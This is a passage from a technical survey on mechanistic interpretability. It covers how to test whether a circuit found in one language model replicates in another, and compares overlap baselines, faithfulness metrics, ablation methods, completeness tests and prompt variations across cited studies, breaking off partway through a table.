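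*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a condition under which a transformer must have several faithful circuits. The proof treats the contributions of edges to the output as additive and approximately linear. Two sets of edges with little overlap are both faithful circuits if, on every prompt, their contributions to each logit differ by less than half of the model's margin for the right answer. For example, if the right answer leads by 2 and swapping one set for the other changes each logit by less than 1, the right answer stays ahead. The theorem does not show how often real models contain such pairs.

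If models often have several valid circuits for the same task, a mismatch between two models may only reflect which circuit each search returned. A researcher who tries enough searches could also find a matching pair and report only that one.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for alternative circuits in Mamba-2, which divides each layer into heads, each with a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the running state. They selected two sets of heads involved in processing the start of a text, one by whether the gate responded specifically to the opening token and the other by how strongly the gate was activated. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two sets shared only 13 heads, an overlap of 0.03. Ablating the first set raised the loss on the opening tokens by 1.7 nats more than ablating random heads, and ablating the second raised it by 2.4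 nats more.

The shared heads might have caused both effects, so Jiang and Zhang ablated only the heads unique to each set. When the model had to predict a line break, both ablations still had an effect, adding 6.6 and 1.7 nats. In the other three combinations of model size and prediction task, only one of the two ablations did more harm than ablating random heads. The evidence that the two sets are separately important is therefore strong in one case out of four.

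Even in that case, ablating either set does harm while the other is intact, so the sets are not substitutes for each other. They look more like two parts of a larger mechanism. If one research group had found the first set in one model and another group had found the second set in another model, they would have reported almost no overlap, even if both models contained both sets.

Jiang and Zhang did not see the same pattern in the original Mamba or in Pythia, so the pattern may depend on the architecture. They recommend selecting components by a second rule and ablating those that only one of the two rules selects, which takes only two extra runs.

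### Reference levels for comparing two models

The overlap between two models' circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits overlap when the search is repeated on the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated the search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. The average was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

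Changing the search method could reduce the overlap to 0.07, but that figure compares circuits of only nine and six edges, both of which disagreed with the full model on most prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. They also note that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because more data or a more accurate search might reduce the instability.

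The repeat overlap within each model gives a rough ceiling for the overlap between them. An overlap of 0.36 between two models would be close to Pythia-1.4B's repeat overlap of 0.385, but less than half of Pythia-70M's 0.795. Without the repeats, a score of 0.36 could look like a failed replication in both cases.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a similar check when comparing the circuits that one model uses for different rating tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the data for one task overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks did. This suggests that sampling noise did not create the overlap between tasks.

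The floor is the overlap with the target model's circuits for unrelated tasks. These made-up scores show why both levels matter:

| Comparison | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches in the source model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Repeated searches in the target model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Source and target, same task | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Source and target, unrelated tasks | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

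Case A is good evidence of a structural match, because the overlap between the two models is almost as high as the overlap within each model, and far higher than the overlap on unrelated tasks. Case B has the same overlap between models, but nearly all of it would appear for any pair of tasks. In case C the structural match fails, but the mechanism could still be the same. All the scores have to use the same search method, kind of component, pairing rule and circuit size, or differences in the procedure will look like differences between the models.

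Researchers should also make these comparisons separately for each pair of models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that for 47 of 80 combinations of a structural and a functional measure, a correlation across all five Pythia models disappeared or reversed within the individual models. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so pooling them can make structure seem to predict function when it does not.

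Case C requires a functional test, which is harder to do between models than within one. Researchers cannot run a GPT-2 circuit directly in Pythia, but they can use the pairing rule to translate it into a set of Pythia components. They can then compare the translated circuit's faithfulness with that of Pythia's own circuit and that of a translated circuit for an unrelated task. If the translated circuit works about as well as Pythia's own and the unrelated one does not, the difference in wiring probably matters little. If the translated circuit fails, the cause could be a different mechanism or a poor pairing rule. To tell which, researchers need to intervene on the components that Pythia itself uses for the task.

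## How faithful and complete the circuit must be in the second model

Researchers who run a translated circuit in the target model must decide whether its faithfulness score is high enough. The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. Tigges and colleagues, for example, required each circuit to reach 80% of the model's performance. But the same score often means different things in two models, so a fixed cut-off often doesn't treat them alike.

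### Two formulas for faithfulness

Let m(model) be the full model's average logit difference on the task, and m(circuit) the logit difference when the circuit runs alone with everything else ablated. The simpler measure of faithfulness is a plain ratio:

m(circuit) / m(model)

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit is a ratio of this kind. The other measure first subtracts a baseline, which is the logit difference that remains when the circuit contributes nothing:

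(m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(model) − m(baseline))

Mueller and colleagues compute the baseline by ablating every component. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, instead uses the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. The two baselines are the same if ablating a component means replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, because ablating every component then reproduces the model's output on that prompt.

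Some invented figures show how much the choice of formula can matter:

| | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrupted baseline | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Circuit alone | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Plain ratio | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Normalised ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.70, the source circuit passes on both measures, but the target circuit fails on the plain ratio and passes on the normalised one. The two measures are related as follows:

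plain = normalised + (1 − normalised) × m(baseline) / m(model)

The plain ratio and the baseline-corrected ratio agree only if the circuit's score equals the full model's or the baseline is zero. In the example, the baseline is −0.33 times the full model's score in the source and −0.83 times in the target, and this difference alone makes the target's plain ratio lower. The baseline also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Swapping the two names in an IOI prompt makes the baseline strongly negative, while using three unrelated names should leave it near zero.

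The same thing happens with real data. Gao and Gao tested their sentence-labelling circuit in Qwen3-4B by keeping 79 heads at the last token and replacing the outputs of the other heads at that position with values from a similar prompt. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The margin fell from 1.14 nats to 0.67 with rare words as labels, and from 0.55 to 0.27 with symbols. When they kept no heads, it was 0.19 with rare words and −0.14 with symbols. The circuit is therefore more faithful with rare words on the plain ratio (0.59, compared with 0.49 for symbols), but more faithful with symbols on the normalised ratio (0.59, compared with 0.51 for rare words).

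Neither measure has to lie between 0 and 1. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences. For one type of ambiguity, the circuit scored 3.48 in Pythia-70M and 0.23 in a Gemma model. For another type, the Gemma circuit scored 0.07. Lowering the threshold for including features moved the score slowly towards 1, but with reversals, so a score of 1 at one circuit size could be a coincidence.

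### How the rest of the model is ablated

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. The original test replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over other prompts.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
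| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute the ratio for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

The edge result is the most awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges, which makes ablating edges the closer test of their claim. If they had seen a score well above 100%, they might have looked for missing parts and published a different circuit.

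The average also hides large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely. Prompts with the names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the other order. Two models could therefore get different averages only because researchers tested them on different mixes of sentence templates.

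Miller and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the edge looks essential. Both results are correct, but the two methods test different things. On IOI, replacing activations with averages over similar prompts preserves whatever makes the model output a name at all, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. When activations are set to zero instead, the circuit also has to make the model output a name.

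Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. A published score for the source circuit is therefore rarely comparable with a new score in the target, so researchers need to rescore the source circuit with the procedure they use on the target.

The choice between zeros and patching affects models by very different amounts. Seth and colleagues used one search method to find circuits in six model families for IOI and for a task that asks for a later year (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17). They scored each circuit twice, first filling the rest of the model with activations from the corrupted prompt and then with zeros:

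| Model | IOI, patched | IOI, zeroed | Later year, patched | Later year, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

All six IOI circuits would pass a cut-off of 0.80 with patching, but only Phi-2's would pass with zeros. Qwen's score with zeros rounds to 0.80 but is 0.799 before rounding. A fixed correction for each model would not help, because Gemma's scores with zeros are low on IOI but high on the other task. The gap between the two methods was even wider for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 with patching and −2.61 with zeros. The score of −2.61 means that the isolated circuit leaned further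 towards complying than the full model does on harmless requests.

The high patching scores are also less impressive than they look because these circuits are large. The Llama-3.2-1B circuit keeps 371 of the model's 528 components (70%), and the others used the same sparsity setting.

Even the choice of average can decide the result. When Gao and Gao first replaced the outputs of the heads outside their 67-head circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit appeared to do nothing. The margins fell from 1.13 and 0.55 nats to −0.79 and −0.88, about the same as when they kept a random set of heads or none at all. They attribute this to the averages being so far from the heads' usual output on the task that the later layers received very abnormal input. Averages over matched prompts did distinguish the circuit from random heads. Researchers who used the ordinary-text averages on a target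 model could have mistaken a broken test for a failed replication. Testing random heads as well would have revealed the problem, because the circuit and the random heads would both have done badly.

### Keeping more than the circuit

A circuit made of edges can also get credit for connections it does not include. This can happen in a source-level evaluation, where the experimenter keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one of the circuit's edges. In an edge-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps only the circuit's edges.

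In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the edges shared by all five word-frequency conditions. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. A comparison across sizes would therefore favour the larger model.

The 85-point figure comes from a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already reached an accuracy of about 0.88, so source-level evaluation could add at most about 12 points. But a circuit translated from another model is likely to be incomplete in the target, and source-level evaluation can raise the accuracy of incomplete circuits the most. It could therefore easily make a poor translation look successful.

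### Circuits of different sizes

Faithfulness usually rises as a circuit gets larger, so a fair comparison has to take size into account. Neither a fixed number of edges nor a fixed share works well across models. Bayat Makou and colleagues' search kept these averages for the copying task:

| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
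| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Larger models generally needed more edges but a smaller share of the total. Pythia-1B is an exception because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M. A limit of 500 edges would suit Pythia-70M but would cut the circuit in Pythia-410M to a seventh of its size. A limit of 5% would allow 66 edges in Pythia-70M and about 4,000 in Pythia-410M. The edge counts depend partly on the search threshold, which Bayat Makou and colleagues set separately for each model.

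Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing one size in their benchmark, MIB. They measure normalised faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. With k as the share of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. A faithfulness of 1.3 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is the better choice for replication because it favors circuits that match the model's behavior, including the effect of components that suppress the correct answer.

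When Gao and Gao expanded their circuit to 189 heads, the margin with symbols as labels rose to 1.44 nats, 2.6 times that of the intact model. They describe the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but it evidently leaves out heads that reduce the margin. It therefore explains how the model finds the label better than it explains how confident the model is.

MIB's scores, which Mueller and colleagues designed for comparing search methods, also have a drawback for comparing a circuit across two models. The integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with more than half of the model's edges get half of the weight. Raising faithfulness by 0.5 at every tested size up to 5% of the edges would increase CPR by only about 0.04. The faithfulness curves themselves are more useful for comparing a circuit across models, especially at the sizes of the circuits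 researchers publish.

### Random circuits and statistical tests

A faithfulness score also needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits beat each of 100 random ones, but this test was easy because the random edges didn't have to form a connected path from input to output. In Seth and colleagues' study, the IOI circuit's logit difference was 7.2 times that of same-size random subgraphs in Llama, but only 1.2 times in Gemma. Gemma's perfect patching score is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right components.

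Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often on random prompts.
- **Independence:** after the experimenter removes the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically independent of how well the full model does.
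- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change its performance more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits hard-coded into models behaved as expected, but none of the four circuits found in trained models passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, and one for completing Python docstrings passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of these four circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

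The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better but not by how much, so a circuit that is far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes if there are too few prompts to reject it, so it is more likely to pass in the target model if it is tested on fewer prompts there than in the source.

Shi and colleagues also propose two looser tests. A circuit is sufficient if it is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, and partially necessary if removing it does more damage than removing a random one. The experimenter can make the sufficiency test harder by drawing larger random circuits. The looser tests suit replication better than the strict ones. If the source circuit fails the strict tests in its own model, requiring the target circuit to pass them would hold it to a higher standard than the source circuit.

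### What a faithful circuit can leave out

Wang and colleagues tested completeness by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way. The experimenter chooses a set K of the circuit's components, removes it from both, and measures the difference:

|m(circuit without K) − m(model without K)|

If a circuit is complete, the gap between its logit difference and the full model's should stay small whichever set K of the circuit's components is removed from both. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and a circuit without the backup name movers has 2.8, so the circuit looks excellent. When the experimenter removes the ordinary name movers from both, the model still reaches 2.85 because its backup heads take over, while the circuit drops to 0.2. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 2.65.

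A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can only test a sample. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier warnings that too small a sample makes the result unreliable. It uses a test that needs less computation, which removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how far performance falls.

A circuit can pass the removal test while leaving out many edges that an equally good circuit contains. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. Yet in Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same condition shared, on average, less than 40% of their combined edges.

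Chen and colleagues explain how this can happen by treating the connections into a component as logic gates:

| Gate | When the receiving component works | Removing one input from a normal run | Restoring one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only with all its inputs | Stops it working | Has no effect |
| OR | With any one input | Has little effect | Makes it work |
| ADDER | In proportion to its inputs | Weakens it | Partly restores it |

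Most search methods remove parts from a normal run, so they find all the inputs to an AND gate but not all the inputs to an OR gate. When a search tests edges one at a time, removing one input to an OR gate changes nothing, so the search discards it. The other input is then essential and is kept, so the order of the search determines which input ends up in the circuit. Methods that score every edge separately with gradients can miss both.

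In this idealised picture, a circuit can be fully faithful while including only one input to each OR gate. It can pass the removal test while including only one input to each AND gate, since removing that input stops the gate working. Each test can miss omissions that the other detects, so a circuit needs to pass both.

Chen and colleagues searched in both directions at once in GPT-2 small, on IOI and two other tasks. Removing the circuits they found this way did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ordinary searches. The two kinds were about equally faithful, so faithfulness alone would not have shown that the ordinary circuits were incomplete. On IOI, the inputs to OR gates almost always came from heads with the same role, which fits the idea that these gates connect backup components. However, real networks have few clean logic gates, and the method sorts edges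 by the same kinds of intervention that define the gates. The labels are therefore best read as describing how edges respond to removal.

Seth and colleagues report a case in GPT-2 small that may involve a backup route. One search method found an IOI circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.89 with patching and 1.00 with zeros, but none of its 15 highest-scoring components were among the published IOI heads. Twelve of them were MLP blocks, which the published circuit leaves out by design. The comparison covered only those 15 components of a much larger circuit, so the published heads may well appear lower in the ranking. Someone who judged replication by faithfulness alone would still have accepted this circuit without learning whether it uses name movers.

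Tests of single heads can miss other groups besides the writer heads in Gao and Gao's circuit. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao also found 24 heads that push against the label the model saw most recently. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads they tested for this role changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats when ablated alone, so the role seemed to be missing. But ablating the 24 highest-ranked candidates together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

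### Comparing the ported circuit with the target's own

Comparing the translated, or ported, circuit with the target's own, or native, circuit can replace an absolute cut-off. With random circuits as the lower reference point, the comparison gives a relative score:

relative score = (ported − random) / (native − random)

All three faithfulness scores have to come from circuits of the same size and from the same test. The relative score can reverse the verdict of an absolute cut-off, as these invented figures show:

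| Faithfulness | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Ported circuit | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Best native circuit | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Random circuits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Relative score | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The circuit passes a cut-off of 0.80 in target B and fails it in target A. But in target A, the ported circuit does almost as well as the best circuit of its size that the search found. In target B, random circuits already achieve most of the score, and the ported circuit closes only about half of the remaining gap. The relative score is the better guide because much of what distorts an absolute score, such as a harsh ablation, affects the ported, random and best circuits alike.

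The standard set by a native circuit depends heavily on the search that found it, however. On IOI, Shao and colleagues' learned translation scored slightly higher than the circuit they found directly in the larger model, probably because the native search had not found the best circuit. In the Pythia models, the gradient-based method EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as Bayat Makou and colleagues' main search to reach half of the full model's accuracy, and the multiple was highest in the largest model. A researcher who used EAP-IG for the native circuit would have set a very low standard. It is safer to run several searches, take the best result, and score every circuit on prompts that none of the searches used.

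The relative score also needs a minimum standard, because if the native circuit barely beats random ones, a ratio close to 1 means only that both circuits fail. The target model also has to perform the task reliably. In MIB's tests, Llama-3.1 8B answered 71% of IOI prompts correctly, compared with 99% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. A faithful circuit in that Llama model would have to reproduce many wrong answers, which the description of the GPT-2 small circuit doesn't predict.

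Comparing circuits of equal size can also hide a real difference. A ported circuit with 200 edges may match the best native circuit of that size, even though the target model needs 1,000 edges to do the task well. It would then be fairest to say that the source circuit replicates as part of a larger one. Scoring native circuits at several sizes would show whether the task needs a larger circuit.

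Gao and Gao use a more lenient rule and apply it to one link of the circuit at a time. A link replicates if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and the matched control has no clear effect. They do not require the effects to be similar in size, and the effects they report differ by up to a factor of three.

For example, they transplanted the output of 20 reader heads from a prompt in which one example sentence had changed class. With rare words as labels, this reproduced 60% of the change in the answer in Qwen, 45% in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. Any cut-off above 60% would count the link as absent from Qwen, the model in which they first described it. A link can still fail their rule, since ablating the heads that detect repeated labels had the predicted effect on the answer in Qwen but not in the other two models. The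 rule works well for showing that a connection exists, but a circuit could pass it at every link and still account for only a small part of the behaviour.

A ported circuit can have a high relative score even if the target does not normally rely on it. The target might have two routes to the answer, with the source circuit matching the one it uses less. Researchers can check by removing from the intact target the ported circuit alone, the native circuit alone, and both together. If removing either one does little damage but removing both destroys the behaviour, the target has two routes, and one of them replicates the source circuit.

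## Which changes of input the match must survive

A faithfulness score describes a circuit's behavior only on the prompts and counterfactuals used to test it. A circuit that scores well in both models on one set of prompts may fail on another, and researchers may find a different circuit if they use a different counterfactual. Anyone who claims a replication therefore has to specify which changes of input the match covers.

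### What each contrast can reveal

Because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between two prompts, the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task", according to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026). Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactuals for the IOI prompt "John and Mary … John", whose answer is "Mary":

| Counterfactual | Right answer | What patching can locate |
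|---|---|---|
| "Alice and Mary … Alice" | Mary | The identity of the repeated name |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | John | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | John | The identity and position of the answer |
| "John and Mary … Alice" | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | None | Nearly every component involved in the task |

Random text would go further still, because it also removes the sentence structure that makes a name likely.

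Suppose one team studies GPT-2 small by swapping the repeated name ("John and Mary … Mary"), and another studies a new model by inserting a third name ("John and Mary … Alice"). The first team would miss a head that signals only that some name has occurred twice, while the second might find it essential. The teams could report different circuits even if the models work identically. If both teams swapped the repeated name, they could report matching circuits even if only one of the models has a head that signals repetition in this way.

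The choice of contrast can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. In a study of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the importance of MLP blocks around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with random noise, but not when they substituted other words.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly depends on. A replication needs to test both models on the same wide range of prompts.

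### Changes that should leave the output alone

The output should change when a relevant variable changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. In the IOI task, it matters which name occurs twice, but the place and the object should not matter. Each test is easy to pass alone, because a patch that carries over everything from another prompt will change the output as predicted, and a patch that carries over nothing will leave it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with held-out families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

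The target should show both kinds of response to about the same degree as the source, which may itself fall short of the ideal. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested published circuits for IOI, for naming a later year and for completing Python docstrings. They replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, then compared the circuit's next-token probabilities with the full model's:

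KL divergence = Σ p(model) × log(p(model) / p(circuit))

The sum includes all tokens, and the result is 0 if the probabilities are identical. The matched version of the test used corrupted IOI prompts that kept the original place and object, while the free version could pair any corrupted prompt with any original.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
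| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

If the full model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean 0.6%. The usual account of the IOI circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should have made little difference. Part of the damage may come from mixing activations about two different scenes, which never happens in normal use. Even so, a target circuit that broke down under free pairing would be behaving like the source circuit.

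### Average and worst-case performance

The matched results also show that an average can hide large errors on individual inputs. The worst IOI case was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On one prompt in which Rachel gives a kiss, the full model correctly predicted "Brandon", but the circuit confidently predicted "Rachel".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. In the free version, six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and a breakdown of all the results by object also showed these two doing especially badly. But the other four cases involved a basketball, and half of the ten used the same corrupted prompt, so romance is at most part of the explanation. The circuit for later years had no comparable failures. With matched pairing, its first choice was an acceptable year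 even in the ten worst cases.

When judging a replication, it would help to know whether the two circuits fail on the same prompts. If the target model's circuit also failed on prompts about kisses and necklaces, both circuits might leave out the same part of the mechanism. If it failed on quite different prompts, the models might differ in the parts that neither circuit includes, even if the circuits' average scores were equal.

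The maximum tends to rise with the number of prompts, so comparing high percentiles is fairer than comparing single worst cases. According to the same study, 1,049 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Being 99.9% confident that the sample's 99.95th percentile is at least as high as the true 99.9th percentile requires 31,236 independent samples.

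Sampling can still miss a failure. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves a circuit stays close to the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs. In their tests on image networks, circuits found by ordinary sampling held up across the whole range in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the software always held up and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for sampling. Hadad and colleagues say such software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so worst-case comparisons of language models still depend on sampling.

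### Prompts that break the described algorithm

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it. One kind mentions the right answer again, by adding that Mary was happy before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so discarding the repeated name leaves no answer. Another kind mentions Mary three times. The table gives the logit differences:

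| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit beats the full model on the altered prompts because of the ablation used to test it. The circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the second "Mary", so the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is repeated and keeps it for "John". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", whereas in the full model S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

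When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads and had to add only 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The heads therefore generalise better than the description of what they do.

Testing a target's circuit only in isolation could hide a real difference between the models. It is more informative to compare how far each full model's performance falls and to check whether the circuit explains the fall. Prompts in which Mary occurs three times would be a good test of Pythia. According to Tigges and colleagues, its copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name that occurs most often. That helps on standard prompts but should hurt on these.

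Larger models are much more accurate than GPT-2 small when the prompt contains an extra mention of the answer. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, GPT-2 small's accuracy was about 99% on standard prompts but only 68% on prompts with the extra mention, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored at least 99.8%. A comparison on standard prompts would not reveal this difference, which could reflect a different mechanism or just a more reliable version of the same one. The choice of prompts can even make the source model look incapable of the task. With a different set, Xu found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the right name only 13% of the time, and concluded that the model does not solve IOI.

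Smaller changes in wording also affect models differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a circuit for each IOI prompt, using both orders of the names and 15 wordings. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clusters, one for each name order, while those in Pythia-160M formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording.

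GPT-2 small seems to mark the answer as the second item in a pair when it comes second, and to rely on more general cues about parallel structure when it comes first. These descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The clusters also don't prove that the mechanisms differ, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare words differed in wiring but transferred well. Still, researchers should compare GPT-2 and Pythia separately for each name order and wording, because an average over all the prompts could hide a match that holds for only some of them.

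### A test the source circuit fails

Variengien, who co-wrote the original IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. In this test, the experimenter replaces activations on paths outside the proposed explanation with those from another prompt, in this case one with the same template but random names. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should survive.

In the first version, only the attention heads had to follow the circuit, while the MLP blocks could pass on information freely. The model kept 50% of its logit difference. It kept 22% in a stricter version that preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt. In the stricter version the standard deviation was 64 percentage points, so the average over 100 prompts is uncertain by about 6 points. If those results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed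 model would have preferred the wrong name on more than a third of prompts.

Variengien gave two reasons why these figures are so far below the original 87%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Scrubbing also tests paths, whereas the original test kept whole heads and so left some indirect paths between them intact. Variengien still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter.

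Since the source keeps only 22%, scrubbing both models with the same explanation and reporting both scores is fairer than setting a fixed cut-off for the target. If the target keeps 20%, the described paths matter about as much as in the source. But the other 80% could depend on completely different paths, so the match covers only a small part of either model's mechanism. If the target keeps 60%, the explanation fits the target better than the source.

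### Transfer between variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another in the same model. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, remembering which item is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants in each pair differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the word order or the vocabulary. The models were GPT-2 small and the two larger models that coped well with the extra mention. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 other prompts.

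The native circuit for variant j is the one found on j itself. The transfer shortfall of another variant's circuit is:

shortfall(i → j) = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

Some shortfall could arise by chance because the test set is small. To estimate how much, they resampled a variant's 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and scored the native circuit on each resample. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the difference in scores as the noise floor. The median floor across variants was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. They excluded one pair because its floor was about 122 points.

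Of the remaining 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. IOI did worse than average, with 3, 14 and 4 of its 21 pairs. These are the seven pairs that failed in both directions, with shortfalls and floors in percentage points:

| Task and model | Variants A and B | A → B | B → A | Floor | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Names; letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
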